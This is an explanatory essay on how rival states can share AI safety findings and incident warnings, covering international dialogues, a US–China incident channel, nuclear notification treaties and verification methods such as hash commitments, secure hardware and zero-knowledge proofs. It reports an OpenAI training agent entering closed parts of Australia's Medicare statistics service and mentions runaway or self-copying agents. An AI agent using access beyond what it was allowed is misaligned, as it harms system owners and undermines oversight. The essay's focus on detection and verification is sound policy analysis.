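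The Singapore Consensus came from a conference on 26 April 2025 attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A committee drafted a list of research problems, and the participants suggested changes. They declared that sharing safety information with competitors would sometimes be in developers' own interest, and gave agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk as an example. The participants themselves exchanged only views on which problems matter, comments on a draft, and a glossary. The glossary's editors warned that its definitions applied only to that document.

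Scientists met again in Singapore in May 2026 and came somewhat closer to exchanging methods. They added a companion report on AI agents, for which leading developers supplied information on their safety practices. The report groups these practices under ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The companies decided what to reveal, but their competitors could learn something practical from the report.

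The claim about sharing became slightly weaker between the two meetings. The 2025 document described areas of mutual interest as research and information that developers would want to share widely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes them as areas where collaboration carries "minimal downside risks". Both documents cite Bucknall's work, and he contributed to the second, so they don't independently confirm his team's ratings. The 2026 document also excludes AI built for a single purpose, such as self-driving cars, so it would exclude State A's radar classifier.

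The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. At the first, in 2023, participants called for an international process to coordinate work on advanced AI, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. At the second, in Beijing in 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. Some participants have returned repeatedly, including Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, who signed the first three statements, according to the web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

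At the third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, participants spent the first day discussing early-warning thresholds, government safety institutes and ways to verify claims about AI, according to IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). They then signed a statement calling AI safety a "global public good" and presented it to policymakers the next day. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says they wanted developers to prove to their own governments that new systems would not cross the red lines. At the fifth meeting, in London, scientists warned that people with few technical skills would gain some state-level cyber attack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

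The public record of these dialogues contains arguments and recommendations but no test data or safety methods. The participants may have shared more in private. The dialogues have also influenced what others study. Bucknall and colleagues chose verification as one of their four kinds of work partly because scientists had recommended it in Venice.

A separate series of talks deals more directly with military AI. Since 2019, the American think tank Brookings and a security centre at Tsinghua University have brought together experts on AI and national security, who have worked on a common glossary. State A's scientists could use such a meeting to discuss general methods for testing classifiers, but they would need their government's permission to mention the airliners.

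Academic papers have carried far more technical knowledge between the two countries than any of these statements. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite. Co-authors have to agree on methods and often share code and unpublished results. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and the figures don't measure how closely the co-authors worked together.

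Joint papers can also differ greatly in how much they transfer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a writer from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, alongside others from Oxford and Berkeley, but it only reviews existing research. A paper that reports a joint experiment transfers much more, but politics can hinder such work. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars in 2026 because of American sanctions, and that several Chinese scientific organisations then stayed away.

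### Whether talks leak technology or flatter a rival

Opponents of such contacts fear that the rival will gain useful technology. In January 2025, RAND accepted that China's researchers would probably discover most American safety methods eventually, but argued that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress became much faster. It proposed continuing to talk about subjects that reveal little about how to build a model, such as risk management, danger thresholds, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute.

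The United States might also learn from these talks. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing whether to introduce it. Former American officials go further in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), arguing that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn about the United States from the same talks, so the argument works best for a state that expects to learn more than it reveals, or that thinks both sides will behave more safely if they understand each other.

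RAND adds that experts should meet now so that they have working relationships when they need them. It cites the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons, but the two countries' weapons engineers had rarely worked together before then. The later work with Russia on warhead safety is a better example.

A stricter limit on technical content also makes the talks less useful. If State A's delegates kept to RAND's list, they could agree with State B that radar classifiers need careful testing but could not explain how to test them. RAND also concedes that even non-technical help might encourage a rival to use AI more boldly.

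Others object that talks make a rival look respectable. A government that appears beside Western scientists as a partner in AI safety can use this to deflect criticism at home or to argue against export controls. RAND does not discuss this objection, but the limited meetings it recommends would address much of it. Experts can compare definitions without a signing ceremony or official praise. In Singapore in 2025, contributors gave their views as individuals, so no government had to endorse them or one another. American officials who refused to call their nuclear cooperation with China "beneficial" could have accepted such a meeting more easily. However, participants in these meetings cannot commit their governments to anything.

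### An order for State A

State A could start by publishing its test procedure without the recordings or any mention of airliners. State B's engineers could use it without accepting a favour from an enemy. Independent experts could confirm that the procedure was sound, which would reduce suspicion of a trick. Other states with similar models would also benefit. If State B already had suitable recordings, State A should protect its own batteries before publishing.

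State A could then tell State B privately that the flaw exists. A public announcement would encourage armed groups and other states to look for ways to fool the batteries, and State B's generals might deny the fault to avoid embarrassment. Because the test procedure would already be public, State B's engineers could check the warning. State A would keep the trigger conditions secret until it had repaired its own batteries. It could withhold the fix for longer and offer it in exchange for a promise about human checks.

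A cautious official might reverse the first two steps and send State B the private warning before publishing the paper. Otherwise, State B's engineers may never read the paper, or may read it and assume that their own models are fine. The warning would give them a reason to look for the test and take it seriously.

The more serious objection is to State A withholding the trigger conditions, because doing so leaves passengers in danger. State B's crews already check every alarm, and a warning that something is wrong gives them little idea when to take extra care. If they knew the conditions, their commander could forbid them to fire in that weather without confirmation from a second source, such as an airliner's transponder signal.

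In the earlier invented figures, State B's flawed system causes State A an expected harm of 2 units a year. Suppose a vague warning reduces that harm by a quarter, to 1.5 units a year, and a precise one reduces it by three-quarters, to 0.5. If State A gives only the vague warning during the nine months it needs to repair its own batteries, it suffers an extra 0.75 units of expected harm. Exposing the unrepaired batteries adds only 0.25 units in the main example, so State A should reveal the conditions at once.

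The same holds even if the conditions lead State B straight to the fix, as long as State B doesn't put more batteries into service or drop its checks. State A would then lose up to 0.5 units of military advantage a year, or 0.375 over the nine months, bringing its total loss to 0.625 units. State A should wait only if exposing its batteries would do it much more harm than in this example, as it might if war seemed close.

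State A can also reduce that risk before the repairs are finished by ordering its crews to find a second source before firing in the dangerous conditions. This might take days to arrange, rather than the nine months needed for the repairs. Attackers could still try to exploit the delay, but the crews would be much less likely to shoot down an airliner. State A could then give State B the trigger conditions within weeks, unless its crews were likely to face an attack that left no time for a second check.

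## Warning a rival about an AI incident

State A can spend weeks deciding how to share a flaw it found in testing, but if one of its batteries aims at an airliner, it will have only hours to decide what to tell State B, which may have watched the incident on its own radar. A notification is a prompt official message from one state to another about an incident. Its main purpose is to stop the other state from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it can do this with very little technical information. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such messages about AI, but they have not said publicly which incidents they will report.

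### From the first alarm to the reply

Before State B hears anything, several people in State A have to act, and each of them has some room to stay silent.

Before a state can warn a rival about an AI incident, a company or military unit must notice it. If an AI agent breaks into a website during training, the only trace may be a few lines in a log that nobody reads. An air-defence crew that nearly fires on an airliner will notice, but may record the event as a routine check. A government that would rather not know about incidents can leave its testers short of staff so that they find nothing it would have to conceal.

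Whoever noticed the incident must then tell the government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both Washington and Beijing would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most of the cases it lists involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. Since November 2025, China has given most network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident.

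Rules for companies don't cover military units, which may hide an accident even from their own government. In January 2020, an air-defence crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guards mistook a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran for a missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Senior commanders reportedly knew within hours, but Iran's president did not learn the truth for two days, and the government denied the shootdown until the third day.

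Once a report arrives, an official compares it with the threshold for warning the rival. If the threshold uses a word such as "serious", the official has a lot of discretion. He can decide that the incident wasn't serious because nobody was hurt, or that he should wait until investigators have found the cause. He would have less discretion if the threshold depended on a plain fact, such as whether an AI agent had entered a computer in the other country without permission.

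The message can also be delayed before it is sent, even if no one refuses to send it. Lawyers may want to check it, an intelligence agency may object to a sentence, or a minister may be travelling. Export controls in both countries may also delay a message that contains technical details. China's ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their control list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

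State B too may prefer silence, because its questions could reveal what its own sensors saw. But unless it replies, State A can't tell whether the warning reached anyone who needed it. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket. The notice never got to the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and the alarm reached the briefcase President Yeltsin could use to order a nuclear strike.

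A hotline improves only the sending of a warning. Suppose that detection, domestic reporting, the threshold decision and sending each work 80 per cent of the time. State B then learns of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of the incidents it should. A hotline that never delayed or lost a message would raise this only to 51 per cent.

### What two nuclear agreements require

On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each side must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation. It must also do so if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the state that would send the notice judges whether it could.

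The 1971 agreement requires each state to give advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. This leaves much less to judgement than deciding whether an accident risks war, because officials can hardly dispute which way a missile will fly.

The agreement does not list what a notice must contain. The two governments are to use their hotline for urgent messages, and either may ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident. The owner of a weapon that is out of control must try to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement is about weapons, so an accident at a power reactor would not trigger it.

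The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted after Chernobyl, works almost the other way round. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It has to give:

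- the time, the place and the nature of the accident;
- the facility or activity involved;
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop;
- the characteristics of the release and its likely behaviour over time;
- the weather, the results of monitoring and any protective measures outside the site.

A government may not know all this on the first day, so under the convention it must send the information it has and provide updates later. The word "assumed" lets officials send their best guess instead of waiting for an inquiry. The sender must also answer questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, and every party must name a contact point that is available at all hours.

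The convention does not require states to report weapons accidents. A separate article says that they may report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would voluntarily report accidents with weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev did something similar that October, before the convention was in force, when he sent Ronald Reagan a private message the day after an explosion damaged a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda.

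A state can find a way to avoid even the compulsory part of the convention. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and thought the Mayak reprocessing plant was the most likely source, but Russia denied this and no state sent a notice. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger anyone, so a government could have argued that the convention did not apply.

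An agreement covering State A's radar problem would need the subject of the 1971 agreement and the provisions of the 1986 convention. Neighbouring states can detect a radioactive cloud, which helped to enforce the convention, but a near miss with an airliner may leave no trace outside the battery.

*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses another arrangement that people often propose as a model for AI, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Staff are on duty around the clock, so a routine notice goes to someone whose job is to read it, without waiting for a president. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the same link for serious cyber incidents, which are closer to a runaway AI agent than anything else the link covers.

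### The American and Chinese channel

By May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was in talks with China about safeguards for the most powerful AI models. He doubted that the two countries would be having these talks if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On 20 September, he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips. This omission made the proposal easier for each side to accept.

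Beijing agreed within a week. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", as worded in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, the term President Trump prefers. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

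In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that besides the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. Exchanging testing practices would go well beyond sharing alerts, because each side would learn how the other looks for flaws. But China's public summary of the agreement did not mention testing, as EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so the exchange was an American expectation and not yet a joint commitment.

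Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, 2026). Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what these would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

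The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This was potentially the trip's most important result for a state worried about air-defence software. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this agreement isn't in any written statement from the talks. It also doesn't cover warning the other side when a person or the software makes a mistake.

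If the two governments meant a conversation between the presidents to count as the promised November exchange, then it took place. There is no public account of a separate session in which officials compared test methods or past incidents, and neither government has announced that the channel is working. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the channel, which is weaker than the September promise to establish it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

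The threshold for a warning is still undefined. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that read one private page on a Chinese government site would require a notice under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

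Nobody has said who will staff the channel either. To stop an agent that is attacking a network, the recipient needs an engineer who can find the right server. But a warning about nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, as Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson argued to VOA. Triolo suggested that technical staff could work from existing safety institutions, presumably the former CAISI on the American side.

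The duties after an alert are equally vague. The public texts do not require the sender to shut down the system or send updates, or the recipient to reply or keep the information confidential. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce misunderstanding, with no means of enforcement or verification. That description is fair, and such measures can be useful, but a government that stayed silent would not currently be breaking any published rule.

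A military near miss might not belong in the new channel, and the military memorandum may suit it better. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each side's "SI models", and few people would call a radar classifier super intelligent. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية* summarises an analysis of a recent case in the magazine *The National Interest*. According to the analysis, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials found the mistake. Beijing had an obvious interest in knowing about the error, but most of the proposed thresholds would not have required Washington to disclose it, because nobody boarded the ship and no computer was attacked.

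### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

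The longer gap, of between 44 and 74 days, came before the company knew about the incident. A reporting deadline would not have shortened it, because such deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. Under a monitoring rule that gave developers a week to review every outside connection made by an agent in training, OpenAI should have found the entry by 25 June. A stricter rule could forbid these agents to contact any site that a person had not approved. That might have prevented the entry, but it would also rule out much useful training.

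OpenAI found the entry in August, and Canberra heard about it 10 to 40 days later, on 10 September. California's 15-day limit might not have made any difference. If OpenAI found the entry on 1 August, the deadline would have been 16 August, 25 days before Canberra heard. But if it found the entry on 31 August, the deadline would have been 15 September, too late to help. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, which would have saved between 7 and 37 days.

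These limits also cover only reports to an American state government, and an entry that injured nobody might not meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. A further rule would be needed to get the report to Canberra. It could simply require the developer to notify, within 72 hours, the owner of any outside system that its agent has entered, in any country. Australia is an ally, so OpenAI could contact its officials without much political risk. A company whose agent had entered a Chinese ministry would probably want Washington's permission first, and the new channel would be the natural way to send the warning.

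Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese health portal instead, and Chinese engineers had traced the intrusion to an American server in July. American officials would have asked OpenAI, which did not yet know, and might then have told Beijing in good faith that no American company was responsible. By August that denial would have looked like a lie. It would have been safer for them to say that they had no information yet and would order a search of the logs. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche on a similar problem from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He writes that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

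### A notice after a near miss

Suppose one of State A's unrepaired batteries tracks an airliner from State B. The model labels it as military, and the crew switches on the radar that guides the missiles. Then an officer notices the airliner's transponder signal and stops the launch. State B's receivers may have recorded the radar signal, so State A should send a notice within hours. The right-hand column of the table is for State A's officials and is not part of the notice.

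| Subject | What the notice states | What it leaves out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One of our air-defence crews took your airliner for a military aircraft and prepared to fire. It did not fire. | How the crew reached its decision, because this would show an attacker how long a battery takes to respond |
| Time and place | The date, the hour and the air route | The battery's position, because State B could attack it |
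| Cause | Our software mislabelled the aircraft, in a way that we have seen in tests. Nobody had ordered an attack. | The radar conditions, until all crews have orders to find a second source before firing in them |
| Present state | The battery no longer relies on the software. We have not raised the alert level of our forces. | Which other batteries use the same model, because they remain vulnerable |
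| Advice | Confirm any software label with a second source before you fire. | The fix, because it would strengthen State B's weapon and State A may want a promise in return |
| Next message | A duty officer's contact details, and an update within 72 hours | Nothing |

Officials will be most tempted to mislead State B in the row on the cause. They could write that the cause was under investigation, which would hide that State A had known about the flaw for months. If State B found out, it would have good reason to distrust every later notice. State A can instead admit that it recognises the error without describing the conditions that trigger it.

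Even the time and place reveal information, because State B can look up the weather on that route and guess that it contributed to the error. But if State A named only the day, State B could not match the notice to its own recordings, and the notice would be much less convincing. State A would lose little by giving the hour, because it should send the conditions themselves in a later update, once its crews have their new orders.

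### How notices go wrong

If the threshold for sending a notice is low, important notices may be overlooked among trivial ones. If State A sends 300 a year and three require action, State B's duty officers will soon stop reading them carefully. The two states could instead reserve the urgent channel for incidents that have affected the other country or nearly done so, and exchange a monthly list of the rest. Each would have to watch for the other hiding embarrassing incidents in the list.

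A high threshold for certainty delays warnings. Officials fear having to withdraw a warning if, for example, an apparent runaway agent turns out to be an engineer's test. But a correction usually does much less harm than a late warning. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and silence about a real incident does 20, State A should send a notice whenever it puts the chance of a real incident above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Each false alarm does more harm as false alarms become more frequent, so the threshold should rise if they do.

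Governments also tend to stop talking when relations are at their worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A minister may refuse a call to show anger, so the people who receive incident notices should be junior enough that nobody sees an answer as a concession. They also need permission to acknowledge messages without asking their superiors. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send each other test messages every hour, which makes it hard for either side to claim the line was down. Triolo thought an AI channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well both sides protected the sensitive information in it.

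State B may also suspect that a notice is a cover for an attack. If State A wanted to break into a network, it could do so and then apologise for a malfunctioning agent. Suppose that State B finds an intruder from State A and initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent. State A reports 80 per cent of its real accidents and sends a false notice after 10 per cent of its attacks. Once a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an attack falls to

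(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 3 per cent.

If State A reported only 10 per cent of its accidents, a notice would be just as likely after an attack as after an accident, and State B's estimate would stay at 20 per cent. A state therefore has to report its minor accidents fairly regularly if it wants rivals to believe it after a major one.

That habit also makes silence more alarming. If a rival reports 80 per cent of its accidents, State B should raise its estimate from 20 to about 53 per cent when it finds an intruder and receives no notice. A delay as long as the one in the Medicare case would then be dangerous even if nobody had tried to hide anything. State A can reduce that danger by telling State B in advance how quickly it detects and reports incidents, so that State B knows how long to wait before treating silence as a bad sign.

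## Showing that a disclosure is true and complete

State B may suspect a trick to weaken its air defences, whether State A sends an urgent notice or a technical paper. Economists call such a message cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. Suppose that the danger from a flaw lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. State B wants its caution to match the danger, but State A wants State B's caution to exceed the danger by an amount b. If b is 0.25 or more, State B learns nothing, because State A would sound equally alarmed in every case. If b is 0.1, State A can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. State B then acts as if the danger were 0.65 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.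 State B wouldn't believe a more exact figure, because State A would always want to exaggerate it slightly.

State A also wants State B's crews to stop aiming at its citizens, so b may be small enough for a vague warning to do some good. To persuade State B to spend money on repairs, State A needs evidence that State B can check.

### What a rival infers from silence

Suppose State A has repaired its air-defence batteries, and State B wants to know how often they still mistake airliners for military aircraft. A test has given a rate of 1, 5 or 30 per cent, and State B thinks the three equally likely. State A can show the real result or keep quiet, but it can't forge one. If it kept quiet whatever the result, State B would assume the average, 12 per cent, so State A would do better to show a result of 1 per cent. State B would then take silence to mean 5 or 30 per cent and assume 17.5 per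 cent, so State A would also show a result of 5 per cent, and State B could conclude from silence that the rate was 30 per cent.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, also economists, each published a version of this argument in 1981. If it always held, a state would gain nothing by hiding a result. But State B has to know that State A ran the test, and in 1985 Ronald Dye showed what happens when the listener is unsure. Suppose State B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that State A has run no test and so has nothing to show. After hearing nothing, State B should estimate the error rate at

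(0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × ⅓ × 30) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × ⅓) = 16.5 per cent.

State A would still disclose a result of 5 per cent, but it can withhold a result of 30 per cent and look almost twice as safe as it is.

| Chance that State A ran the test | Error rate State B should assume after silence | Chance that State A is hiding the bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 90% | 25.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 16.5% | 25% |
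| 10% | 12.6% | 4% |

State B can therefore learn more from silence if State A has agreed in advance to run a specific test by a set date. Even then, State A may be staying silent for the honest reason that the result would reveal military secrets.

Iraq suffered badly from an inference of this kind. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow it. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. Iraq had hidden programmes so well before that the lack of evidence did not reassure them, and the United States invaded the next year.

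A state that wants its rival to believe a disclosure may have to prove three separate claims:

1. this test gave this result;
2. the model tested is the model in use;
3. the state has held nothing else back.

### Repeating the test, and committing to a result

A warning about State B's own models is the easiest disclosure to check because State B can run the test itself, as any competent laboratory could today. If State B suspects that State A doctored the recordings to fool any model, it can record its own airliners in the same conditions. The disadvantage for State A is that it has to reveal the conditions, or at least the procedure.

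If State A isn't ready to reveal the conditions, it can still prove later that it knew them now. It does this with a cryptographic commitment:

1. State A puts the conditions, the recordings and the test result in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and sends State B the string.
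3. Nine months later, after repairing its batteries, it sends the file.
4. State B runs the same function on the file and checks that it gets the same string.

Nobody knows a practical way to make two files that give the same string under a good modern hash function, so State A can't swap in a different file in the meantime. The random number keeps State B from guessing the contents by trying short files that say "heavy rain" or "icing" until one matches.

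Hash functions are widely used, and State B learns nothing from the string. However, State A could commit to a false file. It could also commit to a dozen contradictory files and later reveal whichever one suited it, so State B should accept only one commitment on each subject. A commitment also doesn't protect passengers during the nine months. But it lets State B confirm later that a vague warning was honest, which gives State B more reason to act on the next one.

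Commitments also help expose a state that repeats a test until it gets a good result. A bad model with a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If State A has to register a commitment to the model and the test before every attempt, State B can count the attempts.

### Testing inside secure hardware

State B may want proof about State A's models too, since its airliners fly past State A's batteries. But to let State B repeat the test, State A would have to hand over its model, and State B could then search it for weaknesses for as long as it wanted.

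Secure hardware offers a way to run the test without handing anything over. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory they encrypt so that even the machine's owner can't read it or interfere. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how someone can check remotely what is running inside it. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded, combines it with a new number from the person checking, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Because the number is new for each check, the owner can't reuse an old signed result.

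Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test AI models for safety. Applied to State A and State B, the procedure would be:

1. The secure processor starts a testing program that both states have inspected, and sends signed evidence that it is running that program.
2. State A encrypts its model and State B encrypts its test so that only the processor can open them.
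3. The processor runs the test in a closed-off area and releases a single overall score.
4. It signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test software and the test data, and publishes this in a log.
5. When State A later uses the model, another secure processor loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log, and attaches signed evidence to each answer.

State B learns the score, and State A never sees the recordings. The last step is to show that the tested model is the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could show in court that the car was running the model that passed the audit. State A could similarly show after a near miss that it was running the tested model.

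The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that usually run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to make it fit, and it answered 51 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59 per cent for the uncompressed version. Newer hardware removes most of the overhead. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Nvidia's confidential computing adds less than 7 per cent to the work of running a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

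*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not offer this protection through their standard interfaces for running models. Three of the four provided tools for reporting test results, but none signed the results cryptographically. Ansari expects secure hardware to be ready for this use in two or three years.

Having to trust the processor's manufacturer is a more serious problem for rival states than cost, because the manufacturer will often be based in one of the two countries or in an ally of one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' processors so that each side can choose which result to believe. But then a weakness in any one of the processors could leak the model and the test.

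State A would also have the processor in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the signing keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. With those keys, State A could sign any score it liked. Ansari rated none of the 20 methods in the study adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself. That conclusion is easy to accept, even though the ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

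### Proof without disclosure: the warhead scheme

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a manufacturer. It lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The clearest example comes from nuclear disarmament, where an inspector wants to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but the owner won't reveal how it is built.

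*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. The owner has two small bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She sets out ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. The owner then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and the inspector checks that the totals match. He doesn't learn how many marbles were in the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in those buckets. If the owner rigged one pair, it would escape his first count only one time in ten.

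*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) applies the same idea to warheads, with neutron detectors in place of the buckets. The owner secretly loads each detector with the negative of the image that a real warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a real warhead, the new counts fill in the negative, and every part of the detector ends with about the same total. The inspector then sees a blank picture, whereas a fake warhead would leave a pattern.

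The owner might load one detector to match a fake, so the inspector decides at the last moment which detector to use on which object. A cheating owner then has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in each round, and Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after five rounds. In computer simulations, the scheme exposed a test object with 800 grams of plutonium removed. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later built a working version and showed that it could compare real objects, though they did not use actual warheads.

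Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the scheme in 2015 in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They especially liked the inspector's late choice, but they found several practical weaknesses. The test shows only that the objects are alike, so if the reference object is an empty container, every matching container will pass. The inspector therefore needs independent grounds to trust the reference, such as having watched soldiers remove it from a missile, and has to keep track of it from then on. A failed test can also reveal secrets. If somebody forgot to switch on the neutron source, the detector would still hold the complete negative, and the inspector would see the secret design. A computer can repeat a digital proof thousands of times to rule out chance, but each warhead measurement could take hours.

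AI models are much easier to compare than warheads because identical files give the same hash. But the problem of the reference object remains, because State A can prove a great deal about a file without showing State B whether it came from a battery or from a laboratory that built it for inspectors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI models

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove how well a secret language model does on a test. The two sides first agree on the model's general design and the scoring rule. The model's owner commits to its parameters before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the owner can't train the model on them. The owner then runs the model and produces a proof that works backwards through the layers, showing that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed parameters. The auditor checks the proof without seeing any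 parameters.

The owner took 131 seconds to produce each proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the auditor took less than half a second to check it. These times cover only the model's main mathematical operations, which Liang and colleagues timed individually, so a complete proof would take longer. At 131 seconds each, proving the results of 300 test cases would take about 11 hours. A radar classifier would probably be much smaller, but engineers would have to adapt a method designed for language models.

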